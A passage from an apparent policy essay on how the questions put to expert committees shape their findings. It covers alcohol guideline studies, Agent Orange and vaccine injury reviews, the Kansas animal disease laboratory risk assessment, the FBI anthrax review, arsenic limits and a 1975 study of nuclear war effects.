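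The committee set other limits itself. It used only mortality studies published from January 2019 to September 2023, because an earlier federal review had covered the older ones. Its search found 17,404 articles, and eight of them supplied the main estimate. The committee also commissioned new reviews of original studies instead of updating old reviews.

These choices could decide a verdict by themselves. Both groups looked at cancer of the oesophagus. Shield and colleagues reported a 51% higher risk for men at one drink a day, using a curve that a cancer charity had fitted to 11 long-term studies. The Academies' committee, which required separate data on moderate drinkers and never-drinkers, decided it could not draw a conclusion. Its charge covered "certain types of cancer" and did not impose such a strict rule.

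### The dispute over the ICCPUD panel

Ungar and Swenson (2026) report in *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol* that the alcohol industry campaigned to discredit the ICCPUD draft after it came out. Fox 41 Yakima's *Drinking Alcohol Is Linked to Health Risks, Says Report* quoted one hostile statement at the time, which complained that Congress had never authorised or funded the panel. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee made the same case, calling the study "irretrievably flawed" and saying the guidelines should ignore it.

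The House committee's legal argument is weaker than it sounds. The committee wrote that Congress had "already authorized" the Academies' study, but ICCPUD approved its own work first. The committee also claimed that Congress had twice made the Academies the sole source on alcohol, but neither the 2022 act nor the 2024 act did so. Congress did not tell the two departments to "only consider" the Academies' report until November 2025, ten months after the ICCPUD draft appeared. That law limited what the departments could use but did not make the earlier research illegal.

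The House committee had a better point when it asked why ICCPUD, a body set up to curb underage drinking, was studying adult drinking. SAMHSA replied that ICCPUD was acting on behalf of the HHS secretary, and that the departments had often used interagency groups to review science for the guidelines.

The complaint about the panel's membership is harder to dismiss. The House committee described all six scientists as "anti-alcohol advocates". Some of its evidence is thin, such as its objection that Canada's 2023 guidance on drinking had cited one member's work more than 20 times. But two other members had helped write that guidance, which the committee summarised as saying that no amount of alcohol is safe, and two more had publicly said much the same. The committee also found that one of the contractor's employees, who sat on the board of an alcohol policy group, had largely chosen the panel.

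Robert Vincent, the former SAMHSA official who led the project, told Ungar and Swenson that the researchers had been thoroughly vetted for conflicts of interest and that their findings were sound. But vetting for conflicts does not ensure a range of views, and this panel would probably have struggled to meet the Academies' standard of balance.

The Academies had trouble with their own appointments, leaving three provisional members off the final committee and adding six people between December 2023 and March 2024. The House committee cites a New York Times headline from that December reporting that scientists from a "discredited" alcohol study would not advise on the guidelines.

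### What the guidelines said

In early 2025 health officials were drafting a limit of one drink a day for everyone, according to Rumney (2026) of Reuters. The guidelines the Trump administration published in January 2026 set no limit. They replaced the old figures of two drinks for men and one for women with advice to consume "less alcohol for better overall health".

Vincent, who lost his job in the federal layoffs of 2025, accused the administration of sidelining the ICCPUD study and said he had been asked to "kill" it. An HHS spokesperson denied that the department had ignored the study and said officials had reviewed it alongside the wider evidence. That account is hard to reconcile with the "only consider" law, unless the review took place before November 2025.

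The final advice does not follow clearly from either report. A lower death rate among moderate drinkers is a poor reason to tell them to drink less, although the Academies' breast cancer finding would support that advice. Timothy Naimi, a member of the ICCPUD panel, welcomed the message but wanted it to include a number. The panel published its final study in a journal in June 2026, five months after the guidelines came out. The study reported a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 1,000 at one drink a day and 1 in 25 at two (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

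The wording of the Academies' charge mattered more once Congress made their report the only permitted source. The 2022 act required the guidelines to include a recommendation on alcohol, but the departments had to base it on a study whose authors could not recommend anything.

### How good a test is this?

The comparison is a poor test of framing because the people, methods and studies all differed along with the questions. The charge most plausibly affected the choice between all-cause and attributable deaths, since each group measured what its instructions named. Even here, the effect of the question is hard to separate from the effect of who answered it. Minutes from March 2023, which the House committee published, show officials planning a review of "alcohol attributable deaths, following the Canadian approach". The eventual panel included two people who had helped write the Canadian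 guidance. Officials seem to have settled on the method, though not necessarily the conclusion, and then found people who already used it.

Even with their charges swapped, the two groups would probably not have reached each other's verdicts. If Shield and colleagues had been given the all-cause question, they would likely have found a similar gap in death rates but trusted it much less. If the Academies' committee had been asked for attributable deaths, it would have started from its own lower estimates for stroke and its refusal to draw conclusions about several cancers, and might well have produced a gentler curve.

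The evidence can support both emphases. Dai and colleagues, who worked under neither charge, analysed 843 studies of 20 diseases and found that alcohol raised the risk of 15. For the other five, including heart disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes, the risk appeared to dip at low intakes before rising, though they warned that bias might explain the dip. A committee asked about cancer will therefore report harm from light drinking, and one asked about heart disease may report a benefit, without either misreading the research. Asking one committee for both measures of death would have been a better test, because readers could then have seen how much of the gap came from the measure alone.

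## What changes when the charge sets the standard of proof?

The two alcohol charges differed mainly in which deaths to count. A charge can also set the standard of proof. Two long series of Academies reviews allow a comparison, one on the herbicides, chiefly Agent Orange, that US forces sprayed over Vietnam from 1962 to 1971, and the other on harm from vaccines. Both inform compensation decisions, so the standard of proof affects who gets paid.

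The herbicide committees judged association, while the vaccine committees judged causation. An exposure is associated with a disease when exposed people get the disease more often than other people do, by more than chance would explain. Causation is a stronger claim, because something else may explain the association. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often because they are more likely to smoke, not because lighters cause cancer.

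### Where the two standards came from

In the *Agent Orange Act of 1991*, the U.S. Congress directed the Academies to determine three things about each disease, as far as the data allowed: "whether a statistical association with herbicide exposure exists", how far exposure during service in Vietnam had raised the risk, and whether there was "a plausible biological mechanism or other evidence of a causal relationship". The Academies published the first report in 1994 and had published 11 updates by 2018.

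The committees built their evidence categories on the first question. The latest of those updates, the National Academies' *Veterans and Agent Orange* (2018), says the Act mandated categories based on association "and not on strict causality". But Congress had also asked about causal evidence, so the Act left room for a causal category. Institute of Medicine committees studying the 1991 Gulf War did use one, according to the institute's *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008).

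The vaccine reviews go back to a 1986 law that created a compensation program for vaccine injuries and required the health secretary to consult the Institute of Medicine about serious harms. Two reports, in 1991 and 1994, set out a framework for judging causation, which *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012) reused. Its sponsor, a federal health agency, supplied a list of harms that covered most of the claims for compensation. The committee reported that its charge was to review evidence on "adverse health events associated with specific vaccines". Those words do not demand proof of causation, so the committee seems to have taken that standard largely from its predecessors. In both series, custom explains some of what might look like the sponsor's influence.

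| Herbicides: is there an association? | Entries, 2018 | Vaccines: is there causation? | Vaccine and harm pairs, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: studies show a link, and the committee can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence | 7 | Convincingly supports a causal relationship | 14 |
| Limited or suggestive: studies suggest a link, but the committee cannot rule those out with confidence | 12 | Favors acceptance: strong evidence, but not firm enough to call convincing | 4 |
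| Inadequate or insufficient: studies are too weak, inconsistent or small to tell | More than 30 | Inadequate to accept or reject: sparse, conflicting, weak or merely suggestive evidence | 135 |
| Limited or suggestive evidence of *no* association | 1 | Favors rejection: strong evidence against a causal relationship | 5 |

The herbicide committee could not agree on whether type 2 diabetes belonged in the first row or the second, so the table leaves it out. The vaccine committee reached 158 conclusions, 85% of which were "inadequate to accept or reject". The five claims it rejected included the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

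The two schemes differ in practice in how they treat suggestive evidence. The vaccine committee classified it as "inadequate", along with cases that had no evidence at all. The herbicide committees had a separate category for it, and veterans have received benefits for diseases in that category, including prostate cancer.

However, a rare harm can pass a test of causation but fail a test of association, so causation is not always the harder test. Of the 14 vaccine harms in the top row, 13 rested on strong clinical and biological evidence rather than population studies. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after meningococcal vaccine, evidence from one well-documented patient was enough. The herbicide committees could not have reached a conclusion that way because they read the 1991 Act as requiring evidence from population studies.

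Neither series tested for safety. Vanderbilt University's 2012 news article *Study confirms safety of vaccines* has a misleading headline, since committee members had said the report was not intended to answer whether vaccines are safe. The committee did not assess benefits and warned that "inadequate" meant neither safe nor unsafe.

### One result, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the question can change the answer. Suppose one well-run study follows 10,000 people exposed to a chemical and 20,000 unexposed people. A disease develops in 77 of the exposed people (0.77%) and 110 of the unexposed (0.55%). The relative risk is 0.77 ÷ 0.55 = 1.4.

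The uncertainty depends mostly on the number of cases. The standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is √(1/77 − 1/10,000 + 1/110 − 1/20,000), or about 0.148. Dividing and multiplying the relative risk of 1.4 by e^(1.96 × 0.148) gives a 95% interval of 1.05 to 1.87. Nobody has repeated the study or knows how the chemical could cause the disease.

| Question | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
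| Is there an association? | Does the interval exclude 1, which would mean no difference in risk? | Yes. The herbicide category would be "limited or suggestive", or "sufficient" if the committee could rule out bias and confounding |
| Is there causation? | Does the evidence meet the vaccine committee's rules? | Unknown. A single study without good biological evidence is "inadequate" |
| Has anyone shown the exposure to be safe? | Is the top of the interval below a tolerable increase, here set at 10%? | No. The data are compatible with an 87% increase |

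A newspaper could truthfully report that scientists had linked the chemical to the disease, that they had not established it as a cause, or that they had not shown it to be safe.

The second verdict follows from a rule that the vaccine committee applied to any single study, no matter how large the study, how strong the effect or how narrow the confidence interval. The committee conceded that the rule might seem "overly rigorous" and that policy makers must often act on one study. It defended the rule by saying that it was weighing evidence, not recommending policy. That is reasonable for a scientific review, but the compensation program expected to use the report to help decide claims.

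A result showing no difference would not settle the safety question either. If the relative risk had been 1.0 with an equally wide interval, from 0.75 to 1.34, the study would have found no association, but it could not have ruled out a 34% increase in risk and so would not have met the 10% limit. The vaccine committee had no category for convincing proof of no harm because it thought such proof virtually impossible.

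### Hypertension, from "inadequate" to benefits

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability benefits for illnesses connected to military service. VA presumes this connection for some illnesses, so a veteran who has one of them and served in a qualifying location does not have to prove that service caused it. The 1991 Act required VA to create a presumption whenever it found a "positive association" between herbicides and a disease. Congress defined this as credible evidence for an association that "is equal to or outweighs" the credible evidence against it, so evenly balanced evidence was enough for a presumption.

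Hypertension started in the "inadequate" category. In the 2006 update the committee moved it to "limited or suggestive", mainly because of a new study of the Army Chemical Corps, whose members had handled herbicides. Among those who served in Vietnam, the men who reported spraying had hypertension more often than those who did not. But the overall rate among the corps' Vietnam veterans did not differ significantly from that of a comparison group who had never served there.

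The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refused a presumption in May 2008. In *Health Effects Not Associated With Exposure to Certain Herbicide Agents* (2010), VA explained that "limited or suggestive" evidence did not settle whether the association was "positive" in the legal sense. It then weighed the studies itself. The new study relied on veterans' own reports of their diagnoses, and studies of herbicide factory workers, whose exposure was generally greater, had found no significant increase.

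The next update added six studies and left hypertension in the same category. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) again refused a presumption for hypertension that December, in *Health Outcomes Not Associated With Exposure to Certain Herbicide Agents* (2010), although it had decided to grant presumptions for ischaemic heart disease and Parkinson's disease, which were in the same "limited or suggestive" category. VA was therefore applying a second standard of proof in addition to the Academies' category. The Institute's 2008 committee had already complained that it could not tell how VA weighed the evidence.

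The National Academies announced in November 2018 that hypertension had moved up to "sufficient" (news release, *Vietnam Veterans and Agent Orange Exposure*, 2018). The main reason was a 2016 study by Cypel and colleagues of 3,086 Chemical Corps veterans. After adjusting for age, weight, smoking and other factors, they found that sprayers had 1.74 times the odds of hypertension (95% interval 1.44 to 2.11). They also checked a sample of the veterans' reports against medical records and found 89% agreement, which largely answered VA's earlier objection.

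VA still had not made hypertension presumptive in 2021, when the veterans' group DAV set out the evidence in *Agent Orange Presumptive Diseases* (2021). Congress made it presumptive instead, through the PACT Act of August 2022 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117-168*, 2022). The presumption is in Section 404, according to the bill summary in The Lobby News' *S. 3373*.

The stricter question had already weakened at least one veteran's claim. The record of a 2018 appeal at the Department of Veterans Affairs includes a medical opinion against a hypertension claim, although VA accepted that the veteran had been exposed to herbicides. The examiner noted that the Academies had reported an association but had not said that herbicides *cause* hypertension. The Academies had not sorted the evidence by causation for any disease.

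New evidence moved hypertension between categories, since the question about association stayed the same throughout. It is hard to know which category the disease would have been in under the vaccine committee's rules. Several studies of veterans pointed to an association, and National Academies reviewers cited an experiment in which dioxin, a toxic contaminant of Agent Orange, gave mice high blood pressure, so a committee might have decided that the evidence "favors acceptance". But the studies of workers had mixed results, and a cautious committee could have chosen "inadequate", which would have given Congress much less to act on.

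### Who loses when the evidence is insufficient?

A committee can leave a question open, but officials must still pay or refuse a claim and allow or ban a product. Whoever loses when the evidence is insufficient bears the burden of proof. The injured person usually bears it when the question is whether an exposure causes harm, but the maker bears it when the question is whether anyone has shown a product to be safe. AI developers would likewise bear it under a charge that required proof that superintelligence is safe.

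The 1991 Act moved only part of this burden away from veterans. Evenly balanced evidence now counted in their favor, but too little research still counted against them. In its December 2010 notice, VA refused presumptions for every disease in the "inadequate" category. A veteran with one of these diseases can still file a claim, but Oneida County, Wisconsin, tells its veterans that "it is up to you to prove your condition is service-connected".

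Vaccine claimants face a similar problem. When an injury is not on the program's official list, the officials who decide their cases have often relied on the Institute's reports. If the committee had classed the evidence on a child's illness as "inadequate", the report would give the family little help, even though the committee had not rejected a link to the vaccine.

### The case for the looser standard, and against it

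Congress had a good reason to lighten veterans' burden of proof, because few of them could prove what they had been exposed to. The Institute of Medicine committee of 2008 blamed missing exposure records and poor monitoring of veterans' health. In some cases, such as wartime studies of mustard gas, secrecy had made exposure even harder to prove. A strict standard would have penalized veterans for gaps in the evidence that the government had helped to create. The 1991 Act therefore presumed that Vietnam veterans with a listed disease had been exposed, unless there was affirmative evidence that they had not.

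The main objection is that the government pays for illnesses that military service did not cause. In the invented study, the exposed group would have had 55 cases at the unexposed rate. Even if the chemical is a cause, it explains only 22 of the 77 cases, or 29%, and nobody can tell which. Paying all 77 people would therefore include 55 payments for illnesses that would have happened anyway, but 22 people would miss compensation they deserve if nobody were paid. If each person had to show that the chemical more likely than not caused their illness, all 77 would probably lose, because 29% is less than half. The 2008 committee warned against treating such a fraction as the probability that the chemical caused a particular person's illness, but a claimant may have no better evidence.

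The problem is worse for hypertension because it is so common. In the 2016 study, 81.6% of the men who had sprayed herbicides in Vietnam had it, compared with 64.6% of those who had neither sprayed nor gone to Vietnam. Even if spraying and deployment caused the whole gap, about four in five of the sprayers with hypertension would have had it anyway. The presumption also covers Vietnam veterans who never handled herbicides.

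The 2008 committee made a similar point about prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes, for which it thought herbicides probably mattered much less than age, family history or obesity. It also found the "limited or suggestive" category too broad, since the category covered everything from the mere possibility of an association to one that might be causal. Some of the evidence in that category might not even have met the "equal to or outweighs" test.

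The committee proposed judging causation but keeping a generous threshold. VA would consider a presumption once the evidence made a causal link "at least as likely as not", and a separate estimate would show how much of the disease was due to service. This is clearer than either older scheme because it separates what a committee must prove from how strong the evidence must be. But the proposed category "below equipoise" would combine evidence that leans against a link with evidence too thin to judge, so a veteran could not tell which was the reason a claim failed.

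In the National Academies' *General Summary* of the 2008 report, the committee asked Congress for "a clearer and more consistent charge" on whether association was enough. Ten years later, the herbicide committee was still using the 1991 wording and sorting diseases by association.

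## What can a committee say when asked only to review another body's work?

The herbicide and vaccine committees weighed the research themselves. A sponsor can instead give a committee somebody else's analysis and ask only whether it is sound. The verdict then concerns the analysis, not the activity behind it, so a committee can find serious mistakes in a risk assessment without finding that the activity is dangerous. This limits a committee more than a ban on recommendations like Virginia's, which still let the uranium committee make its own findings about hazards.

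### The Kansas animal disease laboratory

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals, and an outbreak can badly damage a country's livestock trade. The United States has been free of it since 1929. For decades American scientists could study the live virus only on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to replace the aging island laboratory with a National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, which would also handle viruses that kill people. In January 2009 DHS chose a site in Manhattan, Kansas, with about a tenth of the country's cattle within 200 miles.

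The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had doubts about DHS's analysis of an escape. Congress then froze the construction money until DHS had assessed the risks at the site and the Academies had reviewed the assessment. The law required DHS to hire the Academies "to evaluate" that document. The statement of task, which the National Academies printed beside the law, added the restriction that the committee "will not perform an independent evaluation of the safety" of the laboratory. The committee took this to mean that it could not judge the choice of Manhattan or carry out its own risk assessment.

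The charge did give the committee some early influence. Before the contractor started work, DHS brought the committee a draft plan and 28 written questions. DHS had at first meant to look almost entirely at foot-and-mouth virus escaping on the wind. The committee told it to also consider deadlier viruses, and escape through waste or on contaminated objects such as clothes and tools. Recent laboratory escapes had often happened in these ways. DHS agreed to the changes. A committee that may only review a document can therefore still affect its contents if the sponsor consults it early enough.

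### From 70% to 0.1%

In its first assessment, finished in June 2010, DHS described the risk from the laboratory as "extremely low" relative to the risk that the disease would arrive from somewhere else. The committee rejected the comparison because DHS had never estimated the second risk. DHS had also failed to add up its own figures over the laboratory's 50-year life. The National Academies reported that together these figures implied a nearly 70% chance that escaped virus would cause an infection outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. A chance of only about 2.4% a year accumulates to 70% over 50 years, since 1 − (1 − 0.024)^50 ≈ 0.70.

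The 70% figure came from DHS's numbers, which the committee did not trust. It thought the real risks and costs could well be higher. DHS had overlooked the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air, and had assumed that officials could cull 120 to 720 herds a day during an outbreak. The Kansas City public radio station KCUR reported that the risk was "quite high" according to the National Research Council. That shorthand was understandable, but it implied that the Council had made its own estimate, which the committee had no mandate to do.

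In 2011 Congress ordered a revised assessment and a second review with almost the same charge. The headline figure in the new assessment, delivered in February 2012, was more than 600 times lower. The table compares the two assessments, using figures from the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012).

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
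| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70%, for an escape that starts an outbreak | About 0.11%, for any accidental escape |
| Equivalent chance per year | About 1 in 42 | About 1 in 46,000 |
| Likeliest cause | Virus leaving on objects or in workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
| Committee's verdict on the assessment | "not entirely adequate or valid" | "technically inadequate in critical respects" |

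Supporters of the laboratory attributed the lower figure to design changes, according to KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). The second committee accepted that better plans might explain part of the drop. It thought the plans, then 65% complete, appeared sound, and it called the new assessment a "substantial improvement". But it also thought questionable assumptions had made the result artificially low.

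An assessment of this kind breaks an accident into steps and multiplies their probabilities, so errors in the estimates multiply too. In an invented example, virus escapes only if three independent safeguards fail, and each fails one time in ten, so all three fail together one time in 1,000. If analysts estimate each failure at one in 100, they get one in a million, which is a thousand times too low, even though each estimate was off by only a factor of ten.

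The other mistake is to treat related failures as independent. Suppose a worker carries virus out only after forgetting a respirator (one visit in 100) and skipping the exit shower (also one in 100). Multiplying the two rates gives a one in 10,000 chance of both, but a tired worker may well do both. If half of those who forget the respirator also skip the shower, the chance is one in 200, 50 times higher. The committee found both kinds of mistake in the 2012 assessment. DHS had also assumed, with little justification, that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer errors than similar workers elsewhere.

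Other mistakes overstated the risk. DHS had exaggerated the earthquake hazard by perhaps a factor of 20, because it used a measure of shaking that suits taller buildings. It had also assumed that any tornado above a certain wind speed would release all the available virus, however strong the walls. These errors matter because DHS estimated that natural disasters were about 20 times more likely than ordinary work to release virus. Ordinary work therefore contributed only about 0.005% over 50 years, whereas in 2010 it had accounted for the whole 70%. Better plans are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 10,000-fold in that risk.

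The committee concluded that the assessment was "an insufficient basis on which to judge the risks". It did not estimate the risk itself, because it had not been asked to and had only four months. Readers learned that 0.11% was probably too low, but not whether the true chance was nearer 1% or 50%.

### Two committees and a missing question

Members were blunter with reporters, calling the assessment "not trustworthy", according to KCUR. But Greg Baecher, who chaired the committee, said whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political or policy decision about how much risk to accept. He was right about the acceptable level of risk, but the size of the risk is a scientific question, and the charge had kept the committee from answering that too.

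Both committees endorsed the project's purpose, although they were asked only to review another body's work. The first agreed that the country needed such a facility "to be constructed and operated", and the second repeated that the country needed the research capacity. These statements helped the sponsor but did not address whether an assessment was sound. Kansas's two senators and its governor responded to the second review by pressing for the laboratory to go ahead, according to Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012).

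Meanwhile the estimated cost had reached $1.14 billion, and DHS had asked the Academies for a separate study of the alternatives. The National Research Council's *Meeting Critical Laboratory Needs for Animal Agriculture* (2012) compared three options that DHS had chosen: build the laboratory as designed, build a smaller one, or keep Plum Island and rely on foreign laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. The committee could not consider particular sites or compare the risks of the options. It acknowledged that other viable options existed but could not analyze them in depth.

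This committee concluded that the country had to build its own space for studying the most dangerous viruses in large animals. It also thought that a smaller central laboratory, working with partners, could protect the country effectively and might cost less. The National Research Council explained in its summary that the committee could not say how much less because DHS had provided too little information. The president of Kansas State University, whose campus was to host the laboratory, took the report as good news and predicted a larger role for the university, according to dvm360's *Report proposes two options for Kansas National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility*.

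Each charge was reasonable by itself, but together they left out the central question of whether scientists could safely study foot-and-mouth virus on the mainland, in cattle country. The review committee could criticize the department's answer but not give its own. Saying whether the country needed a laboratory was the other committee's job, which did not extend to where to put it or how much risk it would pose.

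The bad reviews did not stop the project. The 2010 law withheld construction money until the results of the review were in, but neither that law nor the 2011 law, which the National Research Council reprinted, required a favorable result. The government built the laboratory in Manhattan and held an opening ceremony in May 2023. The reviews may still have made the laboratory safer. The first committee had objected that the plans left out backup air filters, partly to save money, and the second found that the later plans appeared to meet international safety standards.

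### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI settled on Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, as its suspect. He died of an overdose in July 2008 as the bureau was about to file charges, so no criminal trial would test the evidence against him. That September the FBI's director told the Senate that the bureau was seeking the Academies' independent review of the science.

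The committee for the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) was to decide whether the FBI's techniques were reliable and whether the bureau had "reached appropriate scientific conclusions" from them. It could not assess how much the science added to the case against anyone and would offer no view on guilt or innocence.

The most important evidence was genetic. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which laboratories around the world used for research. When scientists grew the spores, some colonies looked unusual, and FBI contractors developed tests for four of the mutations responsible. The bureau compared the spores in the letters with a collection that grew to 1,070 samples from 20 laboratories. The results drew its attention to RMR-1029, a flask of spores at the Army institute where Ivins worked.

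The committee agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly and that nobody had genetically engineered it. But it found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the original source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The culprit would have had to grow new spores from the flask's contents. The committee found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time this took, and it might have taken two days or several months.

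Alice Gast, the chair, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The AP's reporter wrote that investigators had overstated the science but that the panel had not contradicted their conclusion about Ivins. KPBS (2011) reported that the science alone was "not enough to prove" that Ivins was the perpetrator. The committee had written only about the origin of the spores, so this was an inference, though a fair one, because if the science can't establish which flask the spores came from, it can't establish who used it.

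According to The Washington Times (2011), the FBI, which had requested the review, criticized it as too narrow and pointed out that other methods had helped to identify Ivins. This was an odd complaint, because the charge had left those methods out, and the committee was not asked to examine fibers, fingerprints or handwriting.

The charge also affected what the committee could find out. The National Research Council recorded that officials sometimes deflected the committee's questions as intruding on the criminal investigation, even after it explained that they were scientific. In December 2010, late in the study, the FBI supplied 641 pages on top of the 9,000 or so it had provided earlier. The committee also learned only near the end of the study about samples from an overseas site linked to a terrorist group, some of which had shown inconsistent traces of Ames DNA. It called for a more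 thorough review of them, including the classified documents. The Justice Department had already closed the case in February 2010, a year before the report came out, so the review could not affect that decision, though it could embarrass investigators.

### Arsenic in drinking water

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got a less comfortable answer from another narrow charge. The US limit for arsenic in drinking water had been 50 micrograms per liter since 1942. In 1996 EPA asked for a review of its 1988 risk assessment, which led to the National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (1999). The agency then proposed a limit of 5 micrograms and settled on 10 in January 2001. In March it delayed the new limit, which drew heavy criticism, and asked the Research Council to update the 1999 report.

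The charge for the National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) excluded costs, treatment technology and the choice of limit. But the committee had to determine whether EPA's risk estimates at 3, 5, 10 and 20 micrograms matched the available science. To check this, it calculated its own estimates, shown here as extra lifetime cancers per 10,000 people.

| Arsenic per liter of water | 3 micrograms | 5 micrograms | 10 micrograms | 20 micrograms |
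|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, bladder cancer | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Women, lung cancer | 5 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Men, bladder cancer | 7 | 11 | 23 | 45 |
| Men, lung cancer | 4 | 7 | 14 | 27 |

At the delayed limit of 10 micrograms, the two cancers together came to 30 extra cases per 10,000 women and 37 per 10,000 men. These risks were higher than those EPA had used to set the limit, but consistent with the 1999 report.

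The choice of comparison group probably explains part of the increase. Most of the evidence came from a part of southwestern Taiwan with high arsenic levels in its water. EPA had compared residents who drank more arsenic with those who drank less, because it worried that people there lived differently from people elsewhere. The committee compared them with people outside the affected area, since a new study had found that such differences had little effect. The committee also used American baseline cancer rates. With Taiwanese rates, the totals at 10 micrograms would have fallen to 14 for women and 13 for men. Members disagreed about whether American rates were the better choice.

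Five of the committee's nine members had also served on the 1999 committee, so it was not entirely independent of the earlier work. In its calculations, it declined to use a large Utah study that had found no link between arsenic and internal cancers. One strong reason was that the people in the study belonged to a religion that prohibits smoking but were compared with the whole state, so a low smoking rate could have hidden an effect of arsenic.

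EPA had assigned the review of costs to a working group of its drinking water council and the review of benefits to a panel of its Science Advisory Board, according to an archived EPA page. In October 2001 the agency kept the limit at 10. The committee's estimates fell steadily with the dose, so they gave no reason to choose 10 over 5 or 3. But they made a looser limit very hard to defend on health grounds, even though EPA had paid for the study, as WaterWorld's *National Academies study confirms cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water* noted.

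### Shelter and exposure

A committee asked only to review another body's work can contradict definite written claims, such as DHS's 0.11%, the Justice Department's account of the flask and EPA's cancer estimates. Vaguer claims are harder to challenge. The anthrax committee, for example, struggled to establish what the FBI's scientific conclusions were, because the bureau did not provide them in writing and the Justice Department's public version differed from what officials said in briefings.

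A charge to review only a document protects the sponsor when the document leaves out important questions. Both Kansas assessments covered only accidents, not terrorism, so the reviewers had no estimate of terrorism risk to check. The sponsor can also benefit if people mistake a review of the document for a verdict on what it describes. If the second committee had found the assessment adequate, supporters could have presented this as the Academies calling the laboratory safe. An AI developer could do the same with a favorable review of its safety argument. After an unfavorable review, the sponsor can reply that only the document was flawed. The Kansas committee warned that flaws in the assessment did not imply flaws in the building.

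A charge like the arsenic one would have made that reply harder for DHS to give, because the committee would have had to produce its own figures and compare them with the department's. That would have been more difficult in Kansas, because only a few laboratories in the world resembled the planned one, while the arsenic committee had decades of data on human cancers. Congress could also have withheld the money until reviewers found the assessment adequate. But that would have given unelected experts a veto over a billion-dollar project, and given DHS a much stronger reason to fight over the wording of the reviewers' charge.

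## Did the charge shape the verdicts on nuclear war and climate change?

Scientists have no data on a large nuclear war comparable to the arsenic committee's cancer data, and in the early 1980s they had little on man-made warming. A committee studying this kind of catastrophe has to start by assuming a scenario, such as how many weapons are used or how fast coal burning grows. Somebody also has to decide which places, years and kinds of harm to cover. These choices can set much of a report's tone before the members look at any evidence.

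### Ten thousand megatons

In April 1974, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the worldwide effects of nuclear war. Earlier research had mostly dealt with the countries under attack, but the National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, released in October 1975, concentrated on nations far from the explosions. The committee assumed a war with a total yield of about 10,000 megatons, equivalent to 10 billion tons of TNT, and considered its effects on climate, wildlife, farming, water and human health.

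The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency summarized the findings in a pamphlet, *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975). The war might destroy 30 to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere and 20 to 40% over the southern, with recovery taking perhaps three to ten years. With less ozone to block the sun's ultraviolet light, people in temperate countries would suffer disabling sunburn, and people farther north would suffer snow blindness. Average temperatures might barely change or might fall by a few degrees, and a fall of one degree Celsius would end commercial wheat growing in Canada.

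The focus on distant countries kept the worst of the war out of the findings. The agency's pamphlet cites an estimate that 1,000 weapons, each with a fission yield of one megaton, would immediately kill almost half the US population if they hit US cities. By comparison, the agency estimated that worldwide fallout would cause 1.5 million to 30 million cases of cancer and genetic damage over 30 years, in a world of five billion people. That toll would be terrible, but it suggests that most people outside the target countries would survive the radiation.

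### The president's covering letter

The Academy's press release began by stating that mankind would "probably" survive a nuclear war. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, was more definite in a covering letter bound into the report. He wrote that the study's principal question was whether the biosphere and *Homo sapiens* would survive, and that the answer was yes. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned on arms control, attacked the letter in its newsletter, FAS (1975).

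The newsletter called the letter "bizarre". Handler had announced a conclusion that the study did not really reach, then explained that it was unwarranted because nobody had studied the political, economic and social effects. He had also warned unnamed distant countries not to start a world war in the hope of ruling what was left. The federation thought that no study could be sure humans would survive, and that concluding that mankind "might" survive was of little use to policy makers. It telephoned the arms control agency to warn that the study was about to have the opposite of its intended effect.

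The agency quickly distanced itself from Handler's reading. At the press conference it stressed the "magnitude of our ignorance", and its director, Fred Iklé, wrote in the pamphlet that the remaining uncertainties should themselves deter countries from using nuclear weapons. Handler replied that the letter was personal, but FAS pointed out that it was the only readable part of a highly technical document. The newsletter added that the Academy apparently did not review its president's letters, though it closely reviewed the science in its reports.

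Other readers found little comfort in the report. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarized it as finding that a large war might irreversibly harm the environment, and that nobody could estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) used the committee's report as evidence that human extinction was possible. Schell cited the committee's estimate that nitric oxide, which destroys ozone, might rise to between 5 and 50 times its normal level in the upper atmosphere. At the highest estimate of ozone loss, people outdoors would get incapacitating sunburn in about ten minutes. The committee also did not know whether humans could tolerate the extra vitamin D their skin would produce.

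The study's geographic limit probably made the reassuring headline possible, because a study centered on the United States and the Soviet Union could hardly have led with survival. But the sponsoring agency does not seem to have asked for that headline. It described the study as an inquiry into "all possible consequences" and wanted the results to discourage war. The Academy's president gave the reassurance, in a text the committee did not control.

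### Smoke

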